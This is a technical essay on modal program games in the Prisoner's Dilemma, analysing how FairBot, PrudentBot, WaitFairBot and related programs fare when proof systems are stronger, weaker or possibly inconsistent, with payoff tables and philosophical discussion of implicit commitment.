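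PrudentBot can therefore defect because of a true axiom in a counterpart's proof system, and cooperate despite a false one. FairBot over PA+¬Con(PA) would cooperate with DefectBot only if that system were inconsistent. PA+1 can prove the system consistent, because PA proves that it is consistent if PA is. In symbols, this FairBot's cooperation with DefectBot is □(□⊥ → ⊥), which is true at height 0 and false above it, just as for plain FairBot. So PrudentBot cooperates with the FairBot that SearchBot exploits, and defects against the one whose axioms are all true. This happens because the second condition tests whether PA+1 can prove a counterpart's system consistent, which it can do for some unsound systems but not for some sound ones.

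### A stronger system for the second search

Barasz and colleagues point out that PrudentBot could run its second search in a much higher PA+n instead of PA+1, which they write would "broaden the circle of potential cooperators" without any loss of safety. If PrudentBot runs its first search in PA as before and its second in PA+N, where N = 1 gives the original program, we can work out exactly which FairBots become potential cooperators as N increases.

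FairBot over PA+k cooperates with DefectBot exactly when PA+k is inconsistent, which happens at heights 0 to k. PA+N covers only the heights from N upwards, so it proves that this FairBot defects against DefectBot if and only if N is at least k+1.

If N is greater than k, the second condition is met at every height, and what remains is a match between two FairBots with different axioms, plain FairBot and FairBot over PA+k. They cooperate. If N is k or less, there is at least one height, N itself, that PA+N allows and at which the counterpart cooperates with DefectBot. The second condition then fails from height N+1 upwards, and both programs defect. This gives the rule:

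> PrudentBot with PA+N in its second search cooperates with FairBot over PA+k exactly when N is greater than k.

Take N = 3 as an example:

| | Heights 0 to 2 | Height 3 | Height 4 and up |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot over PA+2 cooperates with DefectBot | true | false | false |
| FairBot over PA+3 cooperates with DefectBot | true | true | false |
| PrudentBot (N = 3) cooperates with FairBot over PA+2 | true | true | true |
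| PrudentBot (N = 3) cooperates with FairBot over PA+3 | true | true | false |

FairBot over PA+2 defects against DefectBot at every height from 3 up, so PrudentBot cooperates with it and both get 2. FairBot over PA+3 still cooperates with DefectBot at height 3, so PrudentBot finds no proof and both get 1. Raising N to 4 would fix this match, but not the one with FairBot over PA+4.

Two PrudentBots with different proof systems can fail to cooperate for the same reason. Whether a PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot depends on its first search, so it passes its counterpart's test only if the counterpart's second system can prove the PrudentBot's first system consistent. Mutual cooperation requires this in both directions. A PrudentBot that uses PA and PA+1 defects against one that uses PA+1 and PA+2, because PA+1 does not prove its own consistency. A PrudentBot that uses PA and PA+100 cooperates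 with one that uses PA+99 and PA+1000. To cooperate widely, a PrudentBot should therefore have a weak first system, which others can easily prove consistent, and a strong second one.

If every PA+N is sound, no value of N lets PrudentBot cooperate with FairBot over ZFC. This FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot if ZFC were inconsistent, so PrudentBot needs PA+N to prove that ZFC is consistent. ZFC proves everything PA+N proves, so if PA+N proved ZFC consistent, ZFC would prove it too and, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, would be inconsistent. PA+N would then have proved something false, which a sound system cannot do. PrudentBot therefore defects, and FairBot over ZFC also defects unless ZFC falsely proves that PrudentBot cooperates. Plain FairBot cooperates with FairBot over ZFC because it doesn't need a proof that ZFC is consistent.

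Using a system outside the series solves the problem, at least for this counterpart. ZFC proves that PA+k is consistent for every k, so a PrudentBot with ZFC in its second search cooperates with any FairBot over one of these systems. To cooperate with FairBot over ZFC, it needs a stronger system, such as ZFC plus the axiom that ZFC is consistent. The argument for mutual cooperation still works, because once the stronger system has a proof that the counterpart defects against DefectBot, PA can check by calculation that this proof exists. But whatever consistent system T the second search uses, T cannot prove its own consistency, so FairBot over T fails the test and PrudentBot defects against it.

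### What a higher N can cost

The consistency of a stronger system is also easier to doubt. If PA+N is inconsistent, contrary to what PrudentBot's author believed, the second search always succeeds. PrudentBot then behaves like FairBot and gets 2 from CooperateBot instead of 3. The height calculation also shows that PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot exactly when PA+N is inconsistent.

A false theorem in the second search can lose PrudentBot at most one point. PrudentBot cooperates only if PA proves that the counterpart cooperates with it, so as long as PA is sound, it gets 2 whenever it cooperates, and the highest possible payoff is 3. A false theorem in the first search can leave PrudentBot with 0. This difference is another reason to keep the first system weak and put the strong axioms in the second.

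Even if every system is sound, a higher N loses a point against some counterparts. One is a variant of JustBot. Barasz and colleagues define JustBot to cooperate when PA proves that its counterpart cooperates with FairBot, and the variant runs the same search in PA+1. PA+1 proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot, so the variant cooperates with PrudentBot regardless of how PrudentBot treats it. Like FairBot over PA+1, the variant would cooperate with DefectBot if PA+1 were inconsistent, so the original PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3. With N = 2, PrudentBot can prove that the variant defects against DefectBot, so it cooperates and gets 2.

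The missing proof happens to help the original PrudentBot in this match. But it is hard to see why anyone would submit a JustBot, which judges a program by how it treats a third party and ignores how it treats JustBot itself. Barasz and colleagues do not expect JustBots to arise naturally. FairBots with stronger axioms seem much more likely, and a higher N gains a point against them, so a high N is the better choice unless one has a particular reason to expect JustBots.

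### Whether to exploit CooperateBot

All of this trouble comes from trying to get 3 points from CooperateBot instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues argue that seeing FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot as a virtue treats programs too much like people. Their example is a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out or stay at home to protect their friends. The cold virus also has a "choice", since it could mutate and put the person in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a larger outbreak, but it is very unlikely to do so. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays the part of CooperateBot. Nobody would feel obliged to go out and infect their friends to repay the virus for not mutating.

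They admit that the example is facetious, but its point is serious. Agents don't come labeled in the world, and with a broad enough idea of what might have happened, almost anything could count as a CooperateBot in some Prisoner's Dilemma. A program that cooperates with every CooperateBot would make concessions to things that would act the same without them.

A natural objection is that some CooperateBots are not like viruses. A person might submit CooperateBot out of trust or kindness, and exploiting that seems wrong. Barasz and colleagues partly answer this by saying that if a player cares about the counterpart's welfare, the payoffs should already include it, and the game may then no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. They also say the case would be different if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, because one might then negotiate with it. So the defence of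 defecting covers only counterparts whose welfare doesn't matter to the player and whose actions don't depend on the player's.

That is a fair description of CooperateBot with the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. It doesn't describe FairBot over PA+1, whose action does depend on what its counterpart will do. PrudentBot defects against it all the same. Here is what plain FairBot and the original PrudentBot get against several counterparts:

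| Counterpart | Plain FairBot gets | PrudentBot gets |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 |
| CupodBot | 3 | 3 |
| Plain FairBot | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 |
| FairBot over PA+1 | 2 | 1 |

Among these counterparts, PrudentBot does better than FairBot if it meets CooperateBot more often than it meets FairBot over PA+1, and worse if it meets CooperateBot less often. Raising N removes the loss in the last row and keeps the gain in the first, so a PrudentBot with a high N has a much stronger practical reason to exploit CooperateBot.

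Critch and colleagues also consider whole populations of programs. They suggest that PrudentBots could drive CooperateBots out of existence, which would make it harder for DefectBots to survive, because a DefectBot gets 3 from a CooperateBot but only 1 from a FairBot, a PrudentBot or another DefectBot. On this view, exploiting CooperateBots does some good, but the effect may not last. Once the CooperateBots are gone, FairBots and PrudentBots all get 2 from one another, so PrudentBots have no advantage left, and their second search takes extra computation. If FairBots gradually replace PrudentBots, CooperateBots can return, since FairBots cooperate with them.

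*Yet More Modal Combat*, an online post, objects that PrudentBot checks what its counterpart would do against DefectBot, in a match that isn't taking place. If the players were real machines, a counterpart facing DefectBot might notice something odd and start to investigate. Its reaction would then be a poor guide to how it behaves in the actual match.

The post proposes a program that considers only the actual match and uses two proof systems, a weak one W and a strong one S. The program defects if W proves that the counterpart cooperates, cooperates if only S proves this, and otherwise defects. W easily proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so the program defects and gets 3. Cooperation that depends on the program's own action is meant to be too hard for W to prove.

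Mutual cooperation in this design still depends on a consistency proof, but the counterpart has to prove W consistent, instead of PrudentBot proving the counterpart's system consistent. A FairBot will cooperate with this program only if it can prove that the program cooperates, which requires proving that the search in W fails. An inconsistent W would prove everything, so the FairBot's system must at least be able to prove that W is consistent, as a comment on the post points out. If W is PA, plain FairBot cannot do this, and both programs defect and get 1. Whoever submits the program therefore has to guess which systems other people's FairBots will use.

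## WaitFairBot: cooperating only if arithmetic is consistent

PrudentBot defects when it cannot prove its counterpart's proof system consistent, but it never tests the system in which it looks for proof that its counterpart will cooperate. A careful programmer might worry about that system too. If PA were inconsistent, plain FairBot would find a proof that DefectBot cooperates, and would get 0. An obvious precaution is to make the program check that PA is consistent before it acts on a PA proof:

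```
WaitFairBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(WaitFairBot) = C"
       and PA is consistent:            return C
    else:                               return D
```

The oracle that decides whether a statement has a proof can also decide whether PA proves a contradiction. (A real computer could only check proofs up to some length, which changes the argument.) If Q is the statement that the counterpart cooperates, WaitFairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves Q and does not prove a contradiction, written □Q ∧ ¬□⊥.

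WaitFairBot acts differently from FairBot, even though its check always passes if PA is consistent. It defects against FairBot, PrudentBot and a copy of itself.

### Why two WaitFairBots defect

Let p be the statement that WaitFairBot cooperates with its copy. The code gives p ↔ □p ∧ ¬□⊥, and PA proves each of these lines:

1. p → ¬□⊥, from the code.
2. □p → □¬□⊥, by the first two rules of GL.
3. □¬□⊥ → □⊥, which is Gödel's second theorem as PA itself proves it.
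4. □p → □⊥, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ¬p, because p needs both □p and ¬□⊥, and line 4 rules that out.

WaitFairBot cooperates only if PA is consistent, so a PA proof that it cooperates would also prove PA consistent. If PA is consistent, no such proof exists, and if PA is inconsistent, WaitFairBot's consistency check fails. Two copies playing each other therefore both defect and get 1 each.

FairBot's code gives □p → p, the premise Löb's theorem requires. WaitFairBot's code gives only the weaker statement that □p → p holds if PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency.

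Plain FairBot gets 3 against CupodBot, but WaitFairBot gets 1. PA can prove that WaitFairBot defects against CupodBot, although it cannot prove that plain FairBot defects against anyone. CupodBot finds the proof and defects too, so both get 1.

### Matches with FairBot and other programs

When WaitFairBot meets plain FairBot, the values by height are:

| | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 and up |
|---|---|---|---|
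| Plain FairBot cooperates | true | false | false |
| WaitFairBot cooperates | false | true | false |

At height 0, where PA is inconsistent, FairBot cooperates with everyone, but WaitFairBot defects because its consistency check fails. At every greater height FairBot's proof search fails, because PA would have to prove that WaitFairBot cooperates, which is false at height 0. WaitFairBot still cooperates at height 1, because FairBot cooperates at height 0, the only lower height. From height 2 upwards, both programs defect.

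The online post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* compares the levels to base reality, a player imagining its opponent, the player imagining its opponent imagining the player, and so on. WaitFairBot's defection at the most deeply nested level is enough to prevent cooperation at all the levels where PA is sound.

At height 1, PA is consistent, so the check passes, but PA proves false statements, and WaitFairBot cooperates with a FairBot that defects. WaitFairBot's safety therefore still depends on 1-consistency, a stronger condition than the consistency it checks.

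If PA is sound, the two programs get these payoffs:

| Counterpart | Plain FairBot gets | WaitFairBot gets |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 |
| CupodBot | 3 | 1 |
| Plain FairBot | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 1 |
| FairBot over PA+1 | 2 | 2 |
| WaitFairBot | 1 | 1 |

WaitFairBot never does better than FairBot against these counterparts. It does cooperate with FairBot over PA+1, which has the consistency of PA as an axiom and so can prove that WaitFairBot's check passes.

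### Higher levels

Barasz and colleagues define a whole series of WaitFairBots, one for each K = 0, 1, 2 and so on. WaitFairBot of level K cooperates exactly when

> ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → Q),

where □ᴷ stands for K boxes in a row. The first half states that PA+K is consistent, and the second that PA+K proves the counterpart cooperates. When K is 0 there are no boxes in front of the second ⊥, so ¬□ᴷ⊥ is trivially true and the formula reduces to □Q ∧ ¬□⊥, the program above.

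A WaitFairBot of level K defects against everyone at heights 0 to K, and cooperates at a greater height only if its counterpart cooperates at every height from K up to the one just below. With FairBots over stronger systems, this gives the rule:

> WaitFairBot of level K cooperates with FairBot over PA+k exactly when k is greater than K.

If k is greater than K, PA+k covers only heights at which WaitFairBot's check passes. FairBot then cooperates at every height, and WaitFairBot does so from height K+1 upwards. If k is K or less, PA+k also covers height K, where WaitFairBot defects. FairBot's search fails at every height above K, and WaitFairBot has no reason to cooperate after that. For K = 1:

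| | Heights 0 and 1 | Height 2 | Height 3 and up |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot over PA+1 cooperates | true | false | false |
| WaitFairBot cooperates with FairBot over PA+1 | false | true | false |
| FairBot over PA+2 cooperates | true | true | true |
| WaitFairBot cooperates with FairBot over PA+2 | false | true | true |

PrudentBot, by contrast, sets an upper limit on k. When its second search uses PA+N, it cooperates with FairBot over PA+k only if k is less than N. FairBot can therefore reach mutual cooperation with both programs only if k is greater than K and less than N. For the original PrudentBot and the simplest WaitFairBot, N is 1 and K is 0, so no such k exists.

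Two WaitFairBots defect against each other whatever their levels. Suppose the first has level K and the second has level L, with K no greater than L. The first cooperates only if PA+K proves that the second cooperates, and hence that PA+L is consistent. PA+K cannot prove that PA+L is consistent unless PA+K is itself inconsistent, in which case the first program's check fails. The first program therefore defects at every height, and so does the second.

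### A counterpart that waits too long

Barasz and colleagues introduced these programs to show how hard it is to say what the best modal agent would be. A modal agent can look only a limited number of steps ahead, so it can do badly against a slow enough counterpart. They state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot of level K once K is large enough. They left out the proof because it had grown too long, but sketched it using heights. The part about mutual cooperation takes only a few lines.

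A WaitFairBot of high enough level K never cooperates with a modal agent X that defects against DefectBot. X's action against DefectBot stops changing at some height n, so X defects against DefectBot at height n and above. Suppose K is at least n. X's action at height K depends only on what its counterpart does at lower heights, where WaitFairBot defects against everyone, just as DefectBot does. X therefore defects against WaitFairBot at height K. WaitFairBot cooperates at a greater height only if X cooperated at height K, so it never cooperates with X.

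This result need not hold for a program that isn't a modal agent. FairBot over ZFC cooperates with WaitFairBots of every level, because ZFC proves that every PA+K is consistent. Let f be the statement that this FairBot cooperates with a given WaitFairBot. If PA proves f, then ZFC proves that it does. ZFC therefore proves that the WaitFairBot's search succeeds and its consistency check passes, so it proves that the WaitFairBot cooperates, which makes f true. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □f → f, and by Löb's theorem it proves f.

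### Searching in a stronger system

WaitFairBot fails against its copy because it looks for proofs in the same system whose consistency it requires. A program can avoid this by checking that PA is consistent but looking for its proof in a stronger system, PA+1. If p is the statement that this program cooperates with its copy, then PA+1 proves that a PA+1 proof of p would make p true, because the consistency of PA is an axiom of PA+1. Löb's theorem also holds for PA+1, so PA+1 proves p. Both copies find the proof, both checks pass, and each program gets 2.

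More generally, a program can require one system in the series to be consistent and search in another. FairBot over PA+k requires nothing and searches in PA+k. WaitFairBot of level K requires PA+K and searches in PA+K, and the repaired program requires PA and searches in PA+1. Filling in the heights for any two such programs gives a single rule:

> Two of these programs cooperate exactly when each searches in a stronger system than the one the other requires to be consistent.

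Two FairBots meet this condition because neither requires anything, but two WaitFairBots can't, because each would need a higher level than the other. The repaired program meets it when paired with a copy of itself. It doesn't meet it when paired with plain FairBot, which searches only in PA, so the repaired program and FairBot defect against each other.

The repair also loses some of the protection the check was meant to provide. At height 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, so the repaired program passes its check, finds a PA+1 proof of whatever it looks for, and cooperates even with DefectBot. WaitFairBot doesn't cooperate with DefectBot at any height.

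A program that considers only its own match can't avoid this trade-off. Suppose such a modal agent defects against DefectBot at every height. At height 0 its action doesn't depend on the counterpart, so it also defects against its copy there. At height 1, the copy has so far acted like DefectBot, so the program defects again, and the same reasoning applies at every later height. If PA proves that such a program defects against DefectBot, it must therefore defect against itself.

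Programs that also consider other matches can do better on this point. The online post *Modal SAT self cooperation* starts with a modal agent that gets certain listed programs to cooperate and defects against certain others, and constructs a new agent that keeps all these results and also cooperates with its copy. The new agent recognises its copy by how the copy treats two test programs. The first cooperates with everyone if ⊥ preceded by a certain number of boxes is false, and the second does the same with one more box. The new agent cooperates with the first, defects against the second, and cooperates with any counterpart that it can prove treats them the same way.

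Applying this to WaitFairBot gives a program that cooperates with its copy, although PA proves that it defects against DefectBot. But unlike WaitFairBot, the new program can be exploited, because it cooperates with any counterpart that treats the two test programs correctly, without looking for a proof that the counterpart cooperates in the actual match. A program that cooperates with the first test program and defects against everyone else will get 3 from it.

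### The four simplest unexploitable programs

A 2026 comment on *Is there only one FairBot?*, worked out with the AI model Claude, lists the simplest unexploitable programs. It covers modal agents that consider only their own match and whose formulas never put one box inside another. Such a program can depend only on whether PA proves Q, whether PA proves ¬Q, and whether PA is inconsistent. There are four possible cases:

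- PA is inconsistent, and so proves everything.
- PA is consistent and proves that the counterpart cooperates.
- PA is consistent and proves that the counterpart defects.
- PA is consistent and proves neither.

A program chooses C or D in each case, so there are sixteen programs. An unexploitable one has to defect in the third case, or DefectBot will exploit it. It also has to defect in the fourth, because PA proves neither that SearchBot cooperates nor that it defects, and SearchBot in fact defects. That leaves a free choice in the first two cases, which gives the four formulas in the comment:

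| Formula | Program | If PA is inconsistent | If PA is consistent and proves Q | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⊥ | DefectBot | defects | defects | defect |
| □⊥ | SearchBot | cooperates | defects | defect |
| □Q ∧ ¬□⊥ | WaitFairBot | defects | cooperates | defect |
| □Q | Plain FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperate |

WaitFairBot and plain FairBot choose differently only if PA is inconsistent, but that difference decides whether two copies of the same program cooperate. Of these four programs, only plain FairBot cooperates with its copy, because it would cooperate with everyone if PA were inconsistent.

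The comment answers the post's question of whether FairBot is the only unexploitable program that considers just its own match and cooperates with itself. FairBot is the only one among the sixteen programs, but not once formulas can have boxes nested inside other boxes. The repaired program, whose formula is ¬□⊥ ∧ □(¬□⊥ → Q), also meets these conditions.

### The size of the doubt

None of these arguments uses the probability that PA is inconsistent. An author who puts it at one in a billion would write the same check as one who puts it at one half, and their programs would defect in the same matches. The arguments depend on whether PA can rule out its own inconsistency, which it can't, however unlikely that inconsistency is.

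The payoffs show how badly this can go. Suppose an author gives PA one chance in 1,000 of being inconsistent, and otherwise takes it to be sound. If PA is inconsistent, WaitFairBot gets 3 from plain FairBot, and if PA is sound it gets 1. The author's expected payoffs are then:

| Counterpart | Submitting plain FairBot | Submitting WaitFairBot |
|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 0.999 | 1 |
| CooperateBot | 2 | 2.001 |
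| Plain FairBot | 2 | 1.002 |

The check gains a thousandth of a point against DefectBot and CooperateBot, and loses almost a point against plain FairBot. It is worthwhile against FairBot only if the author thinks PA is more likely to be inconsistent than consistent. If both authors have to choose between these two programs, they get 2 points each by both choosing FairBot and 1 each by both choosing WaitFairBot, whatever the probability that PA is inconsistent.

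A program that reasoned with probabilities could give a tiny doubt little weight, but it would need a different theory. Barasz and colleagues list replacing provability logic with probabilistic reasoning as an open problem.

### Whether one can use PA without believing it consistent

WaitFairBot's author uses PA to predict the counterpart but does not assume that PA is consistent. This attitude isn't obviously coherent, but Andersen (2024) argues in *Logical Akrasia* that there is no comfortable alternative. Andersen uses "logical akrasia" (from the Greek word for weakness of will) to mean relying on a principle that one's own theory does not endorse. One example is a logician who rejects the law of excluded middle ("A or not A") but uses it to prove results about their own logic.

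Anyone who uses PA to sort truths from falsehoods relies on its consistency, because an inconsistent system proves both. But PA does not prove its own consistency. Adding the consistency of PA as an axiom gives PA+1, which has the same problem, and so on without end. So either we remain agnostic about the consistency of PA, which Andersen calls "extremely odd at best", or we are akratic at every step.

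This akrasia is milder than the logician's. If PA is sound, it proves neither its own consistency nor its inconsistency, so adding the claim that PA is consistent gives a consistent theory. Andersen also suggests letting people believe whatever their wider practice of giving reasons can justify, rather than only what their theory proves. That seems right for people, who have reasons to trust PA besides its theorems, but it doesn't help a FairBot or a WaitFairBot, which can act only on proofs. The bot's programmer can have it search for proofs in a stronger system, but then the same problem arises for that system.

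*In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer 2022) had already argued that agnosticism isn't open to someone who is certain of a theory's axioms. Its main premise is that any reason to doubt a consequence of the axioms is also a reason to doubt the axioms. Suppose someone is certain of the axioms but doubts the statement "if the theory proves φ, then φ". There would have to be a plausible scenario in which φ follows from the axioms but is false. The axioms would also have to fail in that scenario, and the person sees no plausible scenario in which they do. So they should be certain of the statement for every φ. When φ is ⊥, the statement means that the theory is consistent.

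Height 0 looks like the scenario that Brauer rules out, since PA's axioms hold there and so does the statement that PA proves a contradiction. *The absoluteness of consistency*, an online essay, explains that such a structure contains extra "numbers" besides the ordinary ones, and that one of these codes the supposed proof of a contradiction. Nobody could write that proof down, so Brauer's argument still holds if "proves" means that a finite proof exists. PA cannot express this restriction, which is why a search in PA can't reproduce the argument even though a person can follow it.

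Brauer also answers an objection from Walter Dean, who argued that some views of mathematics justify a theory without justifying anything stronger. On Daniel Isaacson's view, for example, PA has this special status. Brauer concedes that this view defeats the most general form of the thesis, but maintains that a slightly weaker form is enough to understand what people like us can know.

*Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from two principles about commitment, called invariance and reflection. If they hold, anyone who accepts a suitable theory of arithmetic is committed at least to its uniform reflection principle. This principle, which is much stronger than consistency, is that if the theory proves a formula for a given number, the formula is true of that number.

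But someone can be committed to a claim without having shown it to be true. Gheorghiu (2026), in *On the Concept of Arithmetic Consequence*, attributes this warning to the philosopher Crispin Wright. Someone who discovers that using PA commits them to its consistency could either accept that PA is consistent or stop relying on it, and the commitment alone doesn't determine which they should do.

Gheorghiu proposes that PA "supports" its own consistency without proving it. In this account, a theory supports a claim about all numbers if it supports the claim for every number that its language can name. For each number, PA can show by calculation that the number does not code a proof of a contradiction, and together these results support the general claim. But support depends on the choice of language. If we add an unlimited supply of unused names to the language of arithmetic, PA supports only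 what it proves. In any case, a program couldn't use support in place of proof, because it would have to check infinitely many numbers.

One can study what follows from PA's axioms without believing that they are consistent, as one can study the rules of a game, but someone who submits WaitFairBot risks a payoff of 0 on the truth of what PA proves about the counterpart. PA's consistency isn't enough to guarantee that truth, as SearchBot shows, so it makes little sense to trust PA this far while doubting that it is consistent. Someone with serious doubts about PA would do better to submit a FairBot over a weaker system they trust, such as IΔ₀+EXP. That program doesn't rely on PA, and it still cooperates with plain FairBot.

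## A counterpart whose proof system is inconsistent

WaitFairBot guards against a contradiction in PA, which hardly anyone expects. A contradiction in the counterpart's system is easier to imagine, because the counterpart's author may have chosen much stronger axioms. Gottlob Frege's axioms for arithmetic seemed consistent until 1902, when Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them.

Suppose PA is sound and the counterpart searches for proofs in an inconsistent system T. T proves every statement, so every search succeeds. The counterpart's next action depends on how its code uses proofs.

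### What the programs do when every search succeeds

FairBot over T finds a proof that any counterpart cooperates, so it cooperates with everyone, including DefectBot. CupodBot over T finds a proof that any counterpart defects, so it defects against everyone, including CooperateBot. WaitFairBot over T, which requires T to be consistent, also defects against everyone.

FairBot over T is therefore exploitable, and CupodBot over T exploits others, which neither program does with a sound system.

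A program could also look for proofs of both actions and copy whichever it finds first:

```
FirstProofBot(X):
    go through the proofs in T one by one
    at a proof of "X(FirstProofBot) = C":   return C
    at a proof of "X(FirstProofBot) = D":   return D
```

If T is inconsistent, both proofs exist, so FirstProofBot's action depends on which one it finds first. The proof that DefectBot defects is very short, so FirstProofBot will probably find it before any contradiction and defect. With a more complicated counterpart, it may first find a proof that uses the contradiction to reach a false conclusion.

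The programs of Critch and colleagues, for example, search through proofs in alphabetical order. If two proofs derive the counterpart's action from a contradiction and differ only in whether they conclude C or D, the proof of C comes first because C comes before D in the alphabet. FirstProofBot would then cooperate with any counterpart unless it found a direct proof of defection earlier. The order doesn't affect FairBot or CupodBot, because each looks for only one conclusion.

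### The best reply to a known contradiction

An inconsistent FairBot or CupodBot acts the same way whatever its counterpart does, so the ordinary argument for defecting applies again. DefectBot gets 3 from the FairBot and 1 from the CupodBot, and no program can do better against either. The best program against FirstProofBot defects but is complicated enough that FirstProofBot finds a false proof that it cooperates before a proof that it defects. That program gets 3, while DefectBot probably gets only 1.

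Plain FairBot and PrudentBot respond to the contradiction without any change to their code. PA can prove what the counterpart does by reproducing its successful searches. In this respect an inconsistent counterpart is easier to predict than a consistent one, because PA often cannot prove that a search fails. The payoffs are:

| Counterpart over an inconsistent T | Best reply gets | Plain FairBot gets | PrudentBot gets |
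|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| CupodBot | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| WaitFairBot | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FirstProofBot | up to 3 | 2 or 1 | 3, 2 or 1 |

The inconsistent FairBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PA+1 does not prove that it defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects against this FairBot and gets 3. PrudentBot can't distinguish this FairBot from one that uses a sound ZFC, because it lacks that proof in both cases.

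Plain FairBot copies FirstProofBot's move. PrudentBot gets 1 if FirstProofBot defects against it. If FirstProofBot cooperates with it, PrudentBot gets 3 if FirstProofBot also cooperates with DefectBot, and 2 otherwise.

These results are for searches without a limit. A program with a limit on proof length may stop before it reaches the contradiction.

### When the contradiction is only a possibility

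An author will usually not know whether T is inconsistent. The calculation below does not come from the literature on program games, but it needs only the outcomes already given and a probability. It makes these assumptions:

- The counterpart is certain to be FairBot over T, and its searches have no limit.
- T is inconsistent with probability ε and otherwise sound.
- PA is sound, and T proves everything that PA proves.
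- The author wants the highest expected payoff.

T either contains a contradiction or doesn't, so ε measures the author's uncertainty and not a chance event.

Plain FairBot gets 2 in either case, because two FairBots cooperate whether or not each other's systems are consistent. DefectBot gets 3 if T is inconsistent and 1 if it is sound, which gives an expected payoff of

> 3ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε.

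This is more than 2 only if ε is greater than 1/2. At ε = 0.1, for example, DefectBot's expected payoff is 1.2. An author who thinks T is probably consistent should therefore submit FairBot, even if they have serious doubts.

Cooperating if T is sound and defecting if it is inconsistent would be better still, with an expected payoff of 2 + ε. PrudentBot doesn't achieve this. If PA+1 cannot prove T consistent, PrudentBot defects in both cases and gets 1 + 2ε, the same as DefectBot. If its second search instead uses T+1, which is T with the added axiom that T is consistent, PrudentBot gets 2 in both cases. It finds the proof it needs when T is sound, and it still finds it when T is inconsistent because T+1 is then inconsistent too.

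Having the program check directly that T is consistent doesn't work either, because FairBot over T would then have to prove T consistent before cooperating. WaitFairBot has the same problem with its copy.

A limited check does work. Suppose a program looks through T's proofs of up to a billion symbols, defects if it finds a contradiction, and otherwise acts as plain FairBot. If there is no contradiction that short, PA can prove this by enumerating the same proofs, so the two programs cooperate as usual. The program gets 3 if there is a short contradiction and 2 if there isn't.

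### A counterpart that defects when its system is inconsistent

An inconsistent FairBot is a generous counterpart, but others defect. WaitFairBot over T treats CooperateBot and DefectBot as they treat it if T is sound, and defects against both if T is inconsistent. CooperateBot's expected payoff against it is

> 2(1 − ε) + 0ε = 2(1 − ε),

and DefectBot always gets 1. Cooperating is better if ε is less than 1/2, the same threshold as before, although the risk is now being exploited and not missing a chance to exploit.

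Choosing between two FairBots gives the same payoffs. FairBot over T+1 can prove that WaitFairBot over T passes its consistency check, so the two cooperate if T is sound. If T is inconsistent, FairBot over T+1 cooperates with a program that defects, so its expected payoff is 2(1 − ε), like CooperateBot's. Plain FairBot cannot prove that the check passes, so it defects and gets 1 in both cases. Against this counterpart, adding the consistency of T as an axiom gives a higher expected payoff exactly when T is more likely to be consistent than not.

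### Other payoffs

The threshold of 1/2 depends on the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. In general, let a player get *a* for defecting against a cooperator, *b* for mutual cooperation, *c* for mutual defection and *d* for cooperating with a defector, with *a* > *b* > *c* > *d*. If the inconsistent counterpart cooperates, as FairBot does, then defecting is better when

> ε > (b − c) / (a − c).

If the inconsistent counterpart defects, as WaitFairBot does, then defecting is better when

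> ε > (b − c) / (b − d).

Oesterheld uses the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 in his 2022 note. He explains them to Filan, in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a 2026 interview, as a choice between taking $1 for oneself and giving the other player $3. Cooperation is worth more in this game, so it takes more doubt to justify defecting:

| Payoffs a, b, c, d | Threshold if the inconsistent counterpart cooperates | Threshold if it defects |
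|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The last row, a common choice in studies of the repeated game, shows that the two thresholds can differ. They are equal only when defecting gains the same amount against a cooperator as against a defector.

### Why any doubt is enough for some programs

PrudentBot defects against FairBot over ZFC no matter how small the probability that ZFC is inconsistent. If that probability is one in 1,000, PrudentBot's expected payoff is 1.002 and plain FairBot's is 2. If an author knows that the counterpart is FairBot over ZFC, submitting PrudentBot makes sense only if the author believes ZFC is more likely to be inconsistent than not.

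The difference arises because, in a calculation by heights, defection at a single height can prevent cooperation at every greater height, while an expected-payoff calculation weights the inconsistent case by only ε.

Fear that the other author will defect is no reason to replace FairBot with DefectBot, even if that fear spreads between the authors. If the other author does submit DefectBot, plain FairBot defects and gets 1, just as DefectBot would have.

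### Running the counterpart's code

A player can run the counterpart's code instead of relying on its logic. If FairBot uses an inconsistent T and returns C when it reads a certain program, it cooperates with that program, even if its reasons are bad. Duclaux and colleagues describe a successful simulation as a concrete computational proof of what a program does. Such a proof needs only basic arithmetic and doesn't depend on T.

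A program that always runs its counterpart and copies the result works if one author submits first, because the second author then does best by submitting a program that cooperates. But two such programs would run each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with the program that sometimes cooperates outright, which he calls the ε-grounded FairBot. Since ε already stands for the probability of inconsistency, let δ be the program's probability of cooperating outright:

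```
GroundedFairBot(X):
    with probability δ:   return C
    otherwise:            return X(GroundedFairBot)
```

When GroundedFairBot meets its copy, the first program usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, and so on. The probability that the chain is still going after n steps is (1 − δ)ⁿ, which approaches 0, so the chain is certain to end. It can end only when a program cooperates outright, and every earlier program then copies that move. Both players therefore cooperate with certainty, and each gets 2.

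This proof uses neither Löb's theorem nor any assumption about the consistency of a proof system. It also works if the two programs have different values of δ, and even if one of them has δ = 0 and always copies.

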